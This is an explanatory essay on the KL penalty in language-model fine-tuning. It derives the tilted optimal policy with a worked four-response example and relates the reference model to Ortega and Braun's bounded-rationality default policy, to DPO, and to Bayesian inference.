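# The reference model in language-model fine-tuning as the default policy of a bounded decision-maker

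## The fine-tuning objective and its exact solution

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given a prompt and the text generated so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for each prompt x, a language model defines a probability distribution over complete responses y, usually written π(y | x). The π stands for "policy", which in reinforcement learning (the study of learning from rewards) means a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) uses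 the common set-up, in which the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and then usually train it further on examples of good answers. Reward-based fine-tuning starts from the resulting model, which still produces a mixture of good and bad responses. A reward function r assigns a number to each response. It may be a second neural network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, in which case the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or a program that checks whether the answer to a maths problem is right. The training procedure samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable.

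Maximising reward and nothing else has an awkward solution. If one response scores higher than all the others, the policy with the highest expected reward produces that response every time, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, and the variety of the original model disappears. Learned reward functions also contain errors, and training can raise the probability of exactly those responses that they overrate. Practitioners therefore keep a frozen model, usually the one from which training starts, and subtract a penalty for departing from it. This is the reference model, π_ref. For a single prompt the objective is

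J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The second is a penalty coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the reference model. The coefficient sets how much reward is needed to offset each unit of divergence. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this kind of KL penalty as the most popular way to restrain optimisation in RLHF implementations as of 2026.

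The theory of bounded rationality studies decision-makers who lack the resources to work out the best action. A default policy is the distribution from which such a decision-maker draws its actions when it does not deliberate. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) model a decision-maker that maximises expected utility minus a weighted KL divergence from the default policy. Replacing utility with reward and the default policy with the reference model gives the fine-tuning objective.

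### KL divergence

The full name is Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the definition is

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The divergence of the new policy from the reference model is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. It is measured in nats. If a policy produces each of its responses e ≈ 2.718 times as often as the reference model does, its divergence is one nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

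The divergence is also asymmetric. Because it is an average under π, the penalty is severe when the new policy often produces a response that the reference model almost never would, and infinite if the reference model gives that response no probability. A policy that stops producing a common response altogether incurs only a mild, finite penalty.

In a toy example, one prompt has four possible responses. The reference model produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so its expected reward is 0.75. If a new policy never gives response A and divides the freed probability among the other three in proportion to their reference probabilities, each of them becomes twice as probable. Each log-ratio is then log 2, so the divergence from the reference model is 0.693 nats, and the expected reward doubles to 1.5. A policy that always answers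 D has an expected reward of 3, but its divergence is log 20, or 2.996 nats.

Nobody can compute the sum over responses for a real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. As Lambert explains, training code instead samples a response from the model in training, computes its log-probability under that model and under the reference model, and subtracts the second from the first. A single difference can be negative, but the average over many samples converges to the true divergence.

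### The tilted policy

Which policy maximises J? If the policy can be any distribution whatever, the answer takes a few lines of algebra. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm of the penalty:

J(π) = −β E_π[ log ( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ) ]

The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values summed to one. They sum instead to

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

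which physicists call the partition function. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the tilted policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Now replace the denominator by Z π*(y) and take the constant log Z outside the average. What remains is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

Only the second term depends on π. It is at most zero, and it equals zero only at π = π*. The tilted policy π* is therefore the unique optimum, and the objective's maximum value is β log Z. This result is classical. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives it as a lemma in this form, with the equality holding for every policy, not only at the maximum.

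Any policy falls short of the best value by β times its divergence from π*. This is separate from its divergence from π_ref, which the objective penalises. For the four responses at β = 1, the weights π_ref exp(r) are 0.500, 0.815, 1.108 and 1.004, which add up to Z = 3.428, so the best value is log 3.428 = 1.232. Always answering D gives a reward of 3 and a penalty of 2.996, for a value of 0.004. The unchanged reference model has a value of 0.75, and dropping A gives 1.5 − 0.693 = 0.807. At β = 1, then, always giving the highest-reward response is far worse than no training at all.

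The tilted policy has probabilities 0.146, 0.238, 0.323 and 0.293. Its expected reward is 1.763, and its divergence from the reference is 0.531 nats. Training has raised the expected reward by 1.013, and subtracting the divergence penalty of 0.531 leaves a net gain of 0.482.

The formula starts from each response's probability under the reference model, so a response with zero probability there keeps zero probability whatever its reward. The exponential then multiplies the odds of one response relative to another by e for each β of reward advantage. D has a reward advantage of 3 over A, so at β = 1 its odds relative to A rise by a factor of e³, about 20, from one to ten to roughly two to one. The rewards of other responses don't affect that ratio, because they enter only through Z, which rescales all the probabilities equally. A response that is e^10 times less likely than another under the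 reference model needs a reward advantage of 10β to become equally likely.

| β | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) | Best value, β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (reference model) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.462 | 0.306 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.832 | 0.004 | 0.790 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.763 | 0.531 | 1.232 |
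| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.264 | 0.649 | 2.546 | 1.655 | 1.718 |
| 0.1 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 | 3.000 | 2.994 | 2.700 |

As β grows, the exponential approaches one for every response, so the tilted policy approaches the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability concentrates on the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie, they keep their relative proportions from the reference model. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the best value of the objective, β log Z, as a "soft" value that runs from the reference model's mean reward at large β (0.75 in the example) to the maximum reward at small β (3). Ortega and Braun obtain the same two limits for their decision-maker, which acts from its default when it has no resources and always picks the best action when it faces no penalty for deliberating.

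When β is large, the best value is approximately the reference model's mean reward plus the variance of that reward divided by 2β. With a variance of 0.7875 and β = 10, this gives 0.789, compared with an exact value of 0.790. If the reference model's responses all have the same reward, the variance is zero and fine-tuning cannot raise the mean reward.

Each additional nat of divergence also adds less expected reward than the one before. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.782 of expected reward and 1.123 nats, or about 0.70 of reward per nat. This average must lie between 0.5 and 1 because, along the family of tilted policies, expected reward increases with divergence at a rate of exactly β.

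A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because the tilted policy depends on reward and β only through their ratio, r/β. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving β, so two training runs with the same β but differently scaled reward functions may weigh reward against closeness to the reference model quite differently.

The notation also differs between the two literatures. Fine-tuning papers mostly write β for the penalty per nat of KL divergence, while Ortega and Braun write β for its reciprocal, the decision-maker's resources. If we write λ = 1/β for that resource parameter, the tilted policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(λ r(y)), the objective is E_π[r] − (1/λ) KL(π || π_ref), and the table's row for β = 0.5 is the row for λ = 2. The policy therefore becomes perfectly rational as β goes to infinity in Ortega and Braun's notation, but as β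 goes to zero in the usual fine-tuning notation. The choice of symbol doesn't depend consistently on the field, either. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use λ for the penalty coefficient, and other authors use η.

### One problem for each prompt

Real training covers many prompts, and the objective averages over them:

J(π) = E_x[ E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) || π_ref(· | x)) ]

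With a fixed reference model, each prompt's term in the average depends only on the policy's responses to that prompt. An unrestricted policy can therefore maximise each term separately, which gives one tilted policy and one partition function Z(x) for each prompt.

The same β applies to every prompt, though, and this determines how far the policy moves on each. Suppose we add a second prompt to the four-response example, and all its responses earn a reward of 1. Its tilted policy is the reference model itself, since tilting by a constant changes nothing. At β = 1, the optimal policy diverges from the reference model by 0.531 nats on the first prompt and by zero on the second. The KL penalty thus lets the policy diverge wherever the gain in reward outweighs the penalty, unlike a rule that sets the same limit on divergence for every prompt.

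This separation assumes that the reference is fixed and that the policy can be any distribution. If a designer could choose a single default for all prompts, a change that helped on one prompt would alter the penalty on the others, and the prompts could no longer be solved separately. The second assumption fails for any actual network, which uses the same parameters for all prompts and may be unable to represent π*. Entesari and colleagues study an extreme case in which they freeze every parameter and add adjustable vectors to the model's internal state just before its output layer. This generally cannot produce the tilted policy. By the identity above, the best reachable policy is the one that minimizes KL(π || π*) averaged over prompts. The identity does not show whether a given training run will find that policy.

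### From whole responses to single tokens

So far we have treated a response as a single action. A language model generates one token at a time, so the optimal policy must be expressed as next-token probabilities before a model can implement it.

The KL penalty can be split across tokens because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. As Entesari and colleagues set out, the divergence between two distributions over responses equals the sum over positions of the expected divergence between the next-token distributions, where the expectation is over prefixes generated by the new policy. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually apply the reward model's score at the end of the response and spread the KL penalty across the tokens.

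Reward is harder to split, because most tokens earn nothing on their own. The value of a token lies in what can follow it. Define for any beginning s of a response the quantity

F(s) = β log E_ref[ exp(r/β) | s ]

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference model would complete s. For the empty beginning, F is β log Z; for a finished response it is just the reward. To find the probability that the tilted policy gives to a beginning, add up π* over all its completions. The sum is π_ref(s) exp(F(s)/β) / Z. Dividing this expression for "s followed by token a" by the one for s alone gives the next-token rule:

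π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( (F(sa) − F(s)) / β )

It has the same form as before, the reference probability multiplied by an exponential, but the exponent contains the gain in F instead of the reward. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula by working backwards from the last token with dynamic programming.

F is an unusual kind of average, and replacing it with the ordinary expected reward gives the wrong policy, as the toy example shows. Suppose each response has two tokens, with A and D starting with u, and B and C starting with v. The reference model starts with u 55% of the time. It mostly completes u with the token that gives A, and its completions of u have an average reward of 0.27, compared with 1.33 for v. Tilting the first token by expected reward at β = 0.5 cuts the probability of u to 0.13, but the exact solution gives 0.67. The expected reward is computed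 from the reference model's completions, so it doesn't account for the policy also tilting its second token, which can make D the usual continuation of u. F accounts for this, and is 1.81 for u and 1.57 for v. A policy that tilts its first token by expected reward and its second token correctly reaches an objective of 1.406, while the maximum is 1.718.

At β = 1 the ranking reverses. F is 1.01 for u and 1.45 for v, and the optimal policy starts with u only 44% of the time because the penalty for reaching D is now too large. The better first token can depend on the penalty for departing from the reference later on.

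Zhou and colleagues built a method on the exact formula. They train a small network to predict the distribution of rewards that the reference model would get from each beginning of a response, then use its predictions to reweight the tokens of a much larger model whose parameters stay fixed. On a set of school mathematics problems, they report higher accuracy and a smaller divergence from the reference than earlier methods that tilt by ordinary expected reward. On a path-finding puzzle in the same paper, however, one of those earlier methods did about as well.

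The step from responses to tokens fails in one setting, where the model calls outside tools. Everything above assumes that the text so far plus the next token determines the next situation. This holds for plain text, but a model that calls tools also receives text it did not write. Suppose a tool returns heads or tails with equal probability and heads earns a reward. Tilting whole transcripts would raise the probability of heads above one half, which no choice of tokens can do. Zhang, who notes this problem for language-model agents, keeps the tool's probabilities fixed by taking an ordinary average over what the tool may return and using the exponential average only for the tokens the model chooses.

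Rearranging the next-token rule shows that, at the optimum, β times the log of the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one equals the change in F the token causes. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) both treat this as a way of assigning credit, because it divides one final score among the tokens that led to it. For response D at β = 0.5, the first token, u, receives 0.095 and the second receives 1.187. They add up to 1.282, which is D's reward of 3 minus the starting value of 1.718.

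### Recovering the reward from the policy

The formula for the tilted policy goes from reward to policy. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives the reverse direction:

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

In the four-response example at β = 1, the log-ratios for A to D are −1.232, −0.232, 0.768 and 1.768. Adding log Z = 1.232 to each gives the original rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

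The exact solution is hard to use in practice because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. One can estimate Z(x) by sampling from the reference model, but the estimate depends on drawing rare, high-reward responses. At β = 0.1, nearly all of Z in the example comes from D, and ten samples from the reference model will miss D about 60% of the time. When they do, the estimate of β log Z cannot exceed 2, while the true value is 2.7. Zhang proves that this kind of estimate of β log Z is too low on average.

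Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets round the sum. Its data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. The standard Bradley–Terry model of such choices says that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 1, as between D and C, means a preference 73% of the time. What Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed is that only a difference of rewards appears there. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. The probability that people prefer y₁ becomes

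σ( β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] )

and every quantity in it is one that a computer can read off from two language models. DPO puts the model in training where π* stands and adjusts its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. There is no separate reward model, and the training loop does not have to sample responses. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the 2023 paper reported results as good as or better than those of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reference model remains in the formula, since DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to what the reference model gave it.

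Because this term cancels, preferences determine the reward only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 10 to every reward for one prompt changes Z(x) but not the choices people make or the tilted policy. Rafailov, Sharma and their co-authors show that this shift is the only information lost. For every reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model, subtracting β log Z(x) gives an equivalent one that is exactly β times the log-ratio of some policy to the reference.

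The same argument works in reverse for any model, whatever its origin. A policy that the reference model does not rule out is the exact optimum for one reward function, β times the policy's log-ratio to the reference. This implied reward depends on the reference as much as on the policy. For example, the tilted policy at β = 1 gives C a probability of 0.323 and D a probability of 0.293. Against the original reference, D's implied reward is one unit higher than C's. Against a reference that gives each of the four responses a probability of 0.25, the implied rewards are 0.257 for C and 0.159 for D. The order reverses because D's probability is now only 1.17 times its reference value, down from almost six times.

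## The reference model as a bounded decision-maker's default

The tilted policy follows algebraically from the objective, but the algebra doesn't explain why the objective should include a KL divergence. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) notes that KL is standard practice and that "there is no universal reason" to measure distance from the reference model in this way. Ortega and Braun offer a conditional justification. They assume that a decision-maker must use resources to change what it is likely to do, and they derive the penalty from three conditions on that resource use.

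Their example is an antelope that notices a predator. If the antelope compared every possible flight path before it ran, it would probably be eaten before it finished. Standard decision theory does not account for this difficulty, because it assumes that the decision-maker picks the best option no matter how much effort the search takes.

### Three conditions on the cost of a decision

Ortega and Braun treat deliberation as narrowing down. A decision-maker that has settled on some set of options B goes on to settle on those that also belong to A. Let ρ(A | B) be the cost of that step, in money, time or any other unit of effort, and let p(A | B) be the probability of A under the default policy once B is settled. They require three things:

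1. The cost depends only on the probability, so ρ(A | B) = f(p(A | B)), with the same f for every pair of events.
2. Costs add up: ρ(A ∩ B | C) = ρ(A | C) + ρ(B | A ∩ C). Narrowing down in two steps costs the same as doing it in one.
3. Less probable events cost more to reach.

Ortega and Braun cite a proof that only the logarithm will do. The argument is short. Probabilities multiply along a chain of steps while costs add, so f(xy) = f(x) + f(y) for any two probabilities x and y. It follows that f(1) = 0 (staying put is free), that f(xⁿ) = n f(x), and, by taking roots, that f(x^q) = q f(x) for every positive fraction q. Condition 3 extends this to irrational exponents, since the value at each of them has to lie between the values at the fractions on either side. Now write p as a power of 1/e, with exponent −log p. The result is

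f(p) = −β log p

where β = f(1/e) is the cost of one nat.

The four-response example from the previous section follows this rule. Ruling out A leaves options with a total default probability of 0.50, which gives a penalty of 0.693β. D has a probability of 0.1 among the remaining three, so narrowing them to D adds 2.303β. The total is 2.996β, the same as the penalty for choosing D directly, since its default probability is 0.05. The penalties of 0.693β and 2.996β are also β times the KL divergences of the two policies from the default.

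Additivity is the condition most open to doubt. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, require only that measured resource use rise whenever a computation reduces uncertainty relative to the default. KL divergence meets this requirement, but so do many other measures, including f-divergences, which average a convex function of the ratio between new and default probabilities. Under an f-divergence that is not additive, splitting a decision into steps can reduce its measured resource use. Only multiples of KL are additive, and Gottwald and Braun tentatively interpret KL as the part of resource use that no better search strategy could eliminate. Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, has since generalized the theory to f-divergences, with KL as a special case.

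So the case for KL holds if the effort a decision takes does not depend on how we divide the decision into steps. This property is at least convenient for language models, because it lets us split the penalty on a response across its tokens.

### The molecule in a box

Ortega and Braun also motivate the logarithm physically. A box of volume V contains a single gas molecule, and a compartment at the top takes up a fraction p of the volume, so the molecule is in the compartment with probability p. Pushing it there with a piston compresses the gas from V to pV. If the surroundings hold the temperature T constant, this requires work kT log(1/p), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Making an event of probability p certain therefore takes energy proportional to −log p.

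This shows that at least one physical device follows the law, using kT of energy per nat, or about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Ortega and Braun then treat a coin, a door and a train each as a molecule in a box with its own conversion factor. This is a modelling assumption, and it looks doubtful for the train. Someone who first checks which way the train faces uses energy to turn it only when it faces the wrong way, so the average energy used for turning is proportional to 1 − p.

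The argument also does not determine β for a language model. The developer chooses β, and its value is unrelated to the energy a piston requires. An objection to the physics does not invalidate the theorem, though, because the proof uses only the three conditions.

### From the default to the objective

The theorem prices the step from one set of options to a smaller set. To get from there to a choice among options of different worth, Ortega and Braun first convert each option's default probability into a level of cost, φ₀(x) = −β log p₀(x), so that improbable options lie high and probable ones low. They then suppose that utility lowers an option's level one for one:

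φ(x) = φ₀(x) − U(x)

Turning the new levels back into probabilities gives the tilted policy again:

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(λU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ_x p₀(x) exp(λU(x)) and λ = 1/β

In the example at β = 1, the default levels of A, B, C and D are 0.693, 1.204, 1.897 and 2.996. Subtracting their rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 leaves 0.693, 0.204, −0.103 and −0.004. C now has the lowest level, so it becomes the most probable response, just ahead of D.

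The same distribution maximises

E_p[U] − (1/λ) KL(p || p₀)

which is the free energy. (Physicists give free energy the opposite sign and minimise it.) In other symbols, it is the fine-tuning objective J.

None of the three conditions involves utility, so the assumption that utility offsets effort at a fixed rate is separate. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, had instead placed the conditions on utility itself. In their version, a decision-maker gives more probability to what it finds more desirable, gains in utility add up, and a gain in utility turns out to be a multiple of a log-probability. This version needs no separate assumption about how utility offsets effort, but it ties utility to probability from the outset.

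### What a decision problem is worth

The optimal free energy is β log Z, which Ortega and Braun interpret as a certainty equivalent. In *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) explain the term as the guaranteed utility that the agent would find exactly as good as facing the decision and bearing the cost of deliberating.

At β = 1 the four-response prompt is worth 1.232, so a decision-maker offered a sure reward of 1.2 should turn it down and face the prompt, even though the default responses average only 0.75. At β = 10 the prompt is worth only 0.790, and the decision-maker should take the sure reward. The option to deliberate is worth the excess over the default average, which is 0.482 at β = 1. This interpretation gives Z a meaning that it mostly lacks in fine-tuning papers, where it is an intractable sum that DPO is designed to cancel.

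This interpretation also explains why the probabilities of single tokens depend on the odd average F. Gottwald and Braun show that a decision-maker choosing between further decisions should rank them by their free energy, not by the utility it expects to achieve. F(s) is the certainty equivalent of finishing a response that begins with s.

The previous section gave two limits of β log Z: the best outcome for large λ, and the default's average outcome as λ goes to zero. When λ is large and negative, the value approaches the worst outcome. These limits require Z to include the default p₀, as in the formula above. Ortega and Braun omit p₀ in the corollary where they first print Z, and without it the expression would go to infinity as λ approached zero from above. Their later summary gives the correct form.

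Ortega and Braun use a negative λ for events that the decision-maker does not control and expects to go badly. It can't represent how much the decision-maker is able to deliberate. They treat these events as if an opponent chose them and incurred a penalty for each nat of departure from p₀. If such an opponent picked among the four outcomes, they would be worth 0.457 at λ = −1 and 0.069 at λ = −10, approaching the worst reward, 0, as λ becomes more negative.

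In their 2011 paper, Ortega and Braun let λ differ between the decision-maker's own move and the environment's reply, which solves the problem with tool calls described in the previous section. If heads earns a reward of 1 in that section's coin example, setting λ = 1 for the toss gives heads a probability of 0.73 and the toss a value of 0.62. Setting λ = 0, as Zhang's correction effectively does, keeps the coin fair and gives the toss a value of 0.5.

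### A dictionary, and how far to trust it

| Decision theory | Fine-tuning | Identity of formulas | Claim about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy, p₀ | Reference model, π_ref | Both are the fixed distribution in the KL term | The agent acts from it when it spends nothing |
| Utility, U | Reward, r | Both enter the exponent | The agent, or its owner, wants what r measures |
| Price of a nat, 1/λ | Penalty coefficient, β | Both multiply the KL term | Each nat uses up a scarce resource at this rate |
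| Deliberation, from p₀ to p | Training, from π_ref to π | The endpoints match at the optimum | Something searches for a better response, starting from the default |
| Final policy, p | Tilted policy, π* | Both solve the same problem | The trained network reaches it |
| Certainty equivalent | β log Z | Both are the maximum of the objective | Someone would accept this sure reward in place of the prompt |

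The formulas match on every line, but the claims in the last column are separate, and some are much weaker than others. The claim about the default is fairly safe, since a model with no reward training does sample from π_ref. The claim about the final policy is only approximately true, because a real network may be unable to represent π* and training may not find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the two usual reasons for the KL term, neither of which concerns the effort of deciding. The term keeps the policy where the reward model had training data and where the language is known to be reasonable.

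*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) defends using KL as a stand-in for any resource by arguing that every resource must increase with the amount of information processed. The dictionary needs a stronger assumption. If computing time grew with the square of the information, for example, a fixed penalty per nat would be too low for large departures from the reference model and too high for small ones.

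*Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* (Schach, Gottwald and Braun, 2018) reports an experiment that comes close to testing whether a KL divergence measures deliberation in people. Ten participants reached for one of four overlapping targets, while the experimenters varied how long they had to react and how often each target came up. With less time to plan, movements generally became less precise, and when some targets were more common, people reached for those more precisely. Their performance was generally close to the best that the theory allows for the information they used. The resource here is reaction time, which the experimenters could restrict without reference to any KL divergence, and the default is a habit that people could form from the frequency of the targets.

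The equivalent test for a language model would vary some resource that the model uses for each answer and check whether its divergence from π_ref grows with that resource. *ARES* (2025), which presents a training method for reasoning models, argues on theoretical grounds that limiting KL divergence from the reference model also limits the expected amount of "thinking", measured for example by the length of the reasoning. The result is correct, but it isn't specific to deliberation, because it holds for any bounded quantity. By a standard inequality, a KL limit of 0.02 nats keeps the average length within a tenth of the maximum length from the reference model's average, and the average number of commas is limited in the same way. If the reference model already reasons at great length, the trained model can also do so without penalty.

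### Who is the bounded agent?

In Ortega and Braun's account, a single decision-maker has a default, uses resources to deliberate and takes the action. In fine-tuning, different parties fill these roles, and there are three candidates for the decision-maker.

The deployed model takes the action, but training has already stored the change from π_ref to π* in its parameters, so it does not have to make that change when a prompt arrives. The reference model need not be running. For a given architecture, the tuned model does the same amount of computation per token as the reference model.

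The training process can more plausibly be said to deliberate, since it starts at π_ref, uses computing time and stops some distance away. But β does not limit that computing time. A deeper mismatch with the theory is that the fine-tuning objective includes the trade-off between utility and KL divergence, and the optimiser works on it directly. Ortega and Braun instead assume that the decision-maker cannot reason about its limits. It searches at random until its resources run out, and only an outside observer sees a trade-off, according to *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015). This assumption avoids a regress, because explicitly weighing utility against the resources that deliberation uses would be a harder problem than ignoring them, and solving it would itself need resources.

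Ortega treats learning as a bounded decision in his 2026 paper but assigns the roles differently. The learner observes a training sample, produces an output, and is penalized for how much the sample shapes that output. Its default is the average of its own outputs over possible samples. The result is a theory of overfitting that doesn't involve a frozen reference model.

The remaining candidate for the bounded decision-maker is the developer. Developers choose β, and a change to the model may well burden them, for instance because they have tested the reference model and must now test its successor. On this reading, the default is the model the developer already knows, and the penalty represents the effort of checking a new one or the risk of not checking it. This is coherent, but the penalty no longer represents the effort of deliberation. The party that bears the burden may also differ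 from the one that benefits. In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which concerns AI systems that support decisions, the reference is a "vendor-defined" distribution, while the utility is performance on the task at hand.

The most defensible position is to treat the trade-off as an "as if" description, which Gottwald and Braun suggest as a way out of the regress. A perfectly tuned model behaves as a bounded agent would if its default were π_ref and each nat of divergence from that default reduced its utility by β, whether or not anything in the system deliberates. This reading keeps all the mathematics, including the certainty equivalent and the treatment of tool calls, but gives up the claim that the penalty is there because thinking uses limited resources.

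### Who has applied the theory to language models

Few authors have explicitly treated the reference model as a bounded decision-maker's default. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) penalises divergence from a reference policy, but it draws on satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. *Divergence-based Safety Measure for Large Language Models via Rational Inattention* (2026) uses a related theory, in which observing the state of the world more accurately takes more attention. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), which is about AI assistance, derives the same tilted formula for a response model, including the limit in which the agent stays at its prior policy. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) analyses KL-penalised training of language models in the vocabulary of physics and doesn't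 describe a decision-maker with limited resources.

The closest link between the reference model and a bounded decision-maker's default policy comes from reinforcement learning research outside language. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) cites bounded rationality and calls the distribution in its KL term a "default policy". *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) connects the same kind of penalty with an idea long familiar in cognitive science, that processing information uses up an agent's resources.

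### What the view would change

If we accept the reading, at least in its "as if" form, β is the number of units of reward needed to offset one nat of departure from the reference model. A developer then knows to look for the actual burden of a one-nat departure, but still has to find out how large it is. Ortega is explicit that the theory has "no privileged choice" of the parameter, and that different values express different attitudes of the decision-maker.

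This view also explains why responses vary. A bounded agent spreads its choices because concentrating them further would increase the KL penalty more than it would increase expected reward, so it is not an error for a tuned model to still give C more often than D at β = 1. The randomness here comes from the agent, whereas in the related field of KL control, which uses the same penalty, it comes from the passive dynamics of the environment, such as noise acting on a moving body.

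Finally, the choice of default matters in this theory. Quantal response models, an older account of noisy choice in game theory, are the special case in which every option is equally probable by default, whereas Ortega and Braun regard a separate prior policy as fundamental to their account. For language, a uniform default is very different from a trained one. Suppose every string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 were equally likely by default. To bring one good response to even odds against all the others, its reward would have to exceed theirs by about 1,082β. If the reference model already gives that response a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, an advantage of 50β is enough. Most of what makes a good response attainable is thus in the default before deliberation begins, and a decision-maker with a poor default has to move further from it on every prompt. Fine-tuners usually use the model they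 have just trained as the reference, while in the 2019 work on information asymmetry the default policy is learned alongside the agent.

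## The KL penalty as Bayesian inference

The bounded decision-maker of the previous section incurs a penalty for moving away from its default. Korbak and colleagues start from the same formula but treat the reference model as a prior, which in Bayesian statistics is the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each prior probability by a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis holds, and rescaling the products to sum to one. The tilted policy has the same form, with π_ref(y) as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) in place of the likelihood. On this reading, the KL term is there because an update should keep whatever in the prior the evidence gives no reason to change, rather than as a penalty for moving away from the default.

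### Reward as evidence

Bayes' rule needs something to observe. Korbak and colleagues supply a yes-or-no "optimality" variable O, which they take from control as inference, a framework that treats choosing actions as a problem of probabilistic inference. With β written out, their definition is

p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β)

A probability can't exceed one, so no reward can exceed zero. The four-response example breaks this rule, since at β = 1 response D would have a likelihood of e³, about 20. Subtracting 3 from every reward fixes this and leaves the posterior unchanged, because the constant cancels when we normalize. The likelihoods of A to D become 0.050, 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Multiplying each by its prior probability and adding the products gives p(O = 1) = 0.171, and dividing each product by this sum gives the tilted policy again.

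If a filter accepts each response y from the reference model with probability exp((r(y) − 3)/β) and otherwise discards it, the accepted responses follow the tilted policy exactly. At β = 1 the filter accepts about one response in six. At β = 0.1 it accepts about one in twenty, and nearly all the accepted responses are D.

Subtracting 5 instead of 3 would lower the gatekeeper's acceptance rate to 2.3% at β = 1, but the accepted responses would have the same distribution. So p(O = 1) depends on the constant subtracted, and only the ratios between likelihoods affect the result. If rewards have no upper limit, no constant is large enough to keep every likelihood at or below 1, so no event O has these probabilities, even when the tilted policy exists.

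Suppose β = 1 and r(y) is the log probability that y is inoffensive. Then exp(r(y)) is the probability that y is inoffensive, and O is the event that it is. The posterior is the reference model's distribution over text, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

### The evidence lower bound

The posterior is easy to write down but hard to sample from. Variational inference replaces such a posterior with the closest distribution from a family that we can sample from, which here contains everything the network can represent as its parameters vary. To see that fine-tuning does this, take the log-probability of the evidence, and multiply and divide by any policy π inside the sum:

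log p(O = 1) = log Σ_y π(y) [ π_ref(y) p(O = 1 | y) / π(y) ]

The right-hand side is the logarithm of an average under π. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log p(O = 1) ≥ E_π[r(y)]/β − KL(π || π_ref)

with the shifted rewards. Statisticians call the right-hand side the evidence lower bound. Multiplied by β, it is the fine-tuning objective J minus the constant used in the shift, so whatever raises one raises the other. The gap between the two sides is KL(π || π*), the divergence of the policy from the posterior.

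In the example at β = 1, log p(O = 1) is −1.768. The bound is −2.25 for the unchanged reference model, which is 0.482 too low, and −2.996 for a policy that always answers D, which is 1.228 too low. The bound equals log p(O = 1) only when the policy is the posterior.

Korbak and colleagues concede that they cannot explain one regularity. In earlier RLHF experiments, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the reference model. The tilted policy partly explains this. For a slight tilt, the gain in reward is about V/β and the divergence is about V/(2β²), where V is the variance of the reward under the reference model, so the gain is about √(2V · KL). For the example at β = 1, this formula gives a gain of 0.91, while the true value is 1.01. The explanation is only partial because the models produced during training need not be tilted policies. The bounded-rationality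 reading also predicts the same curve.

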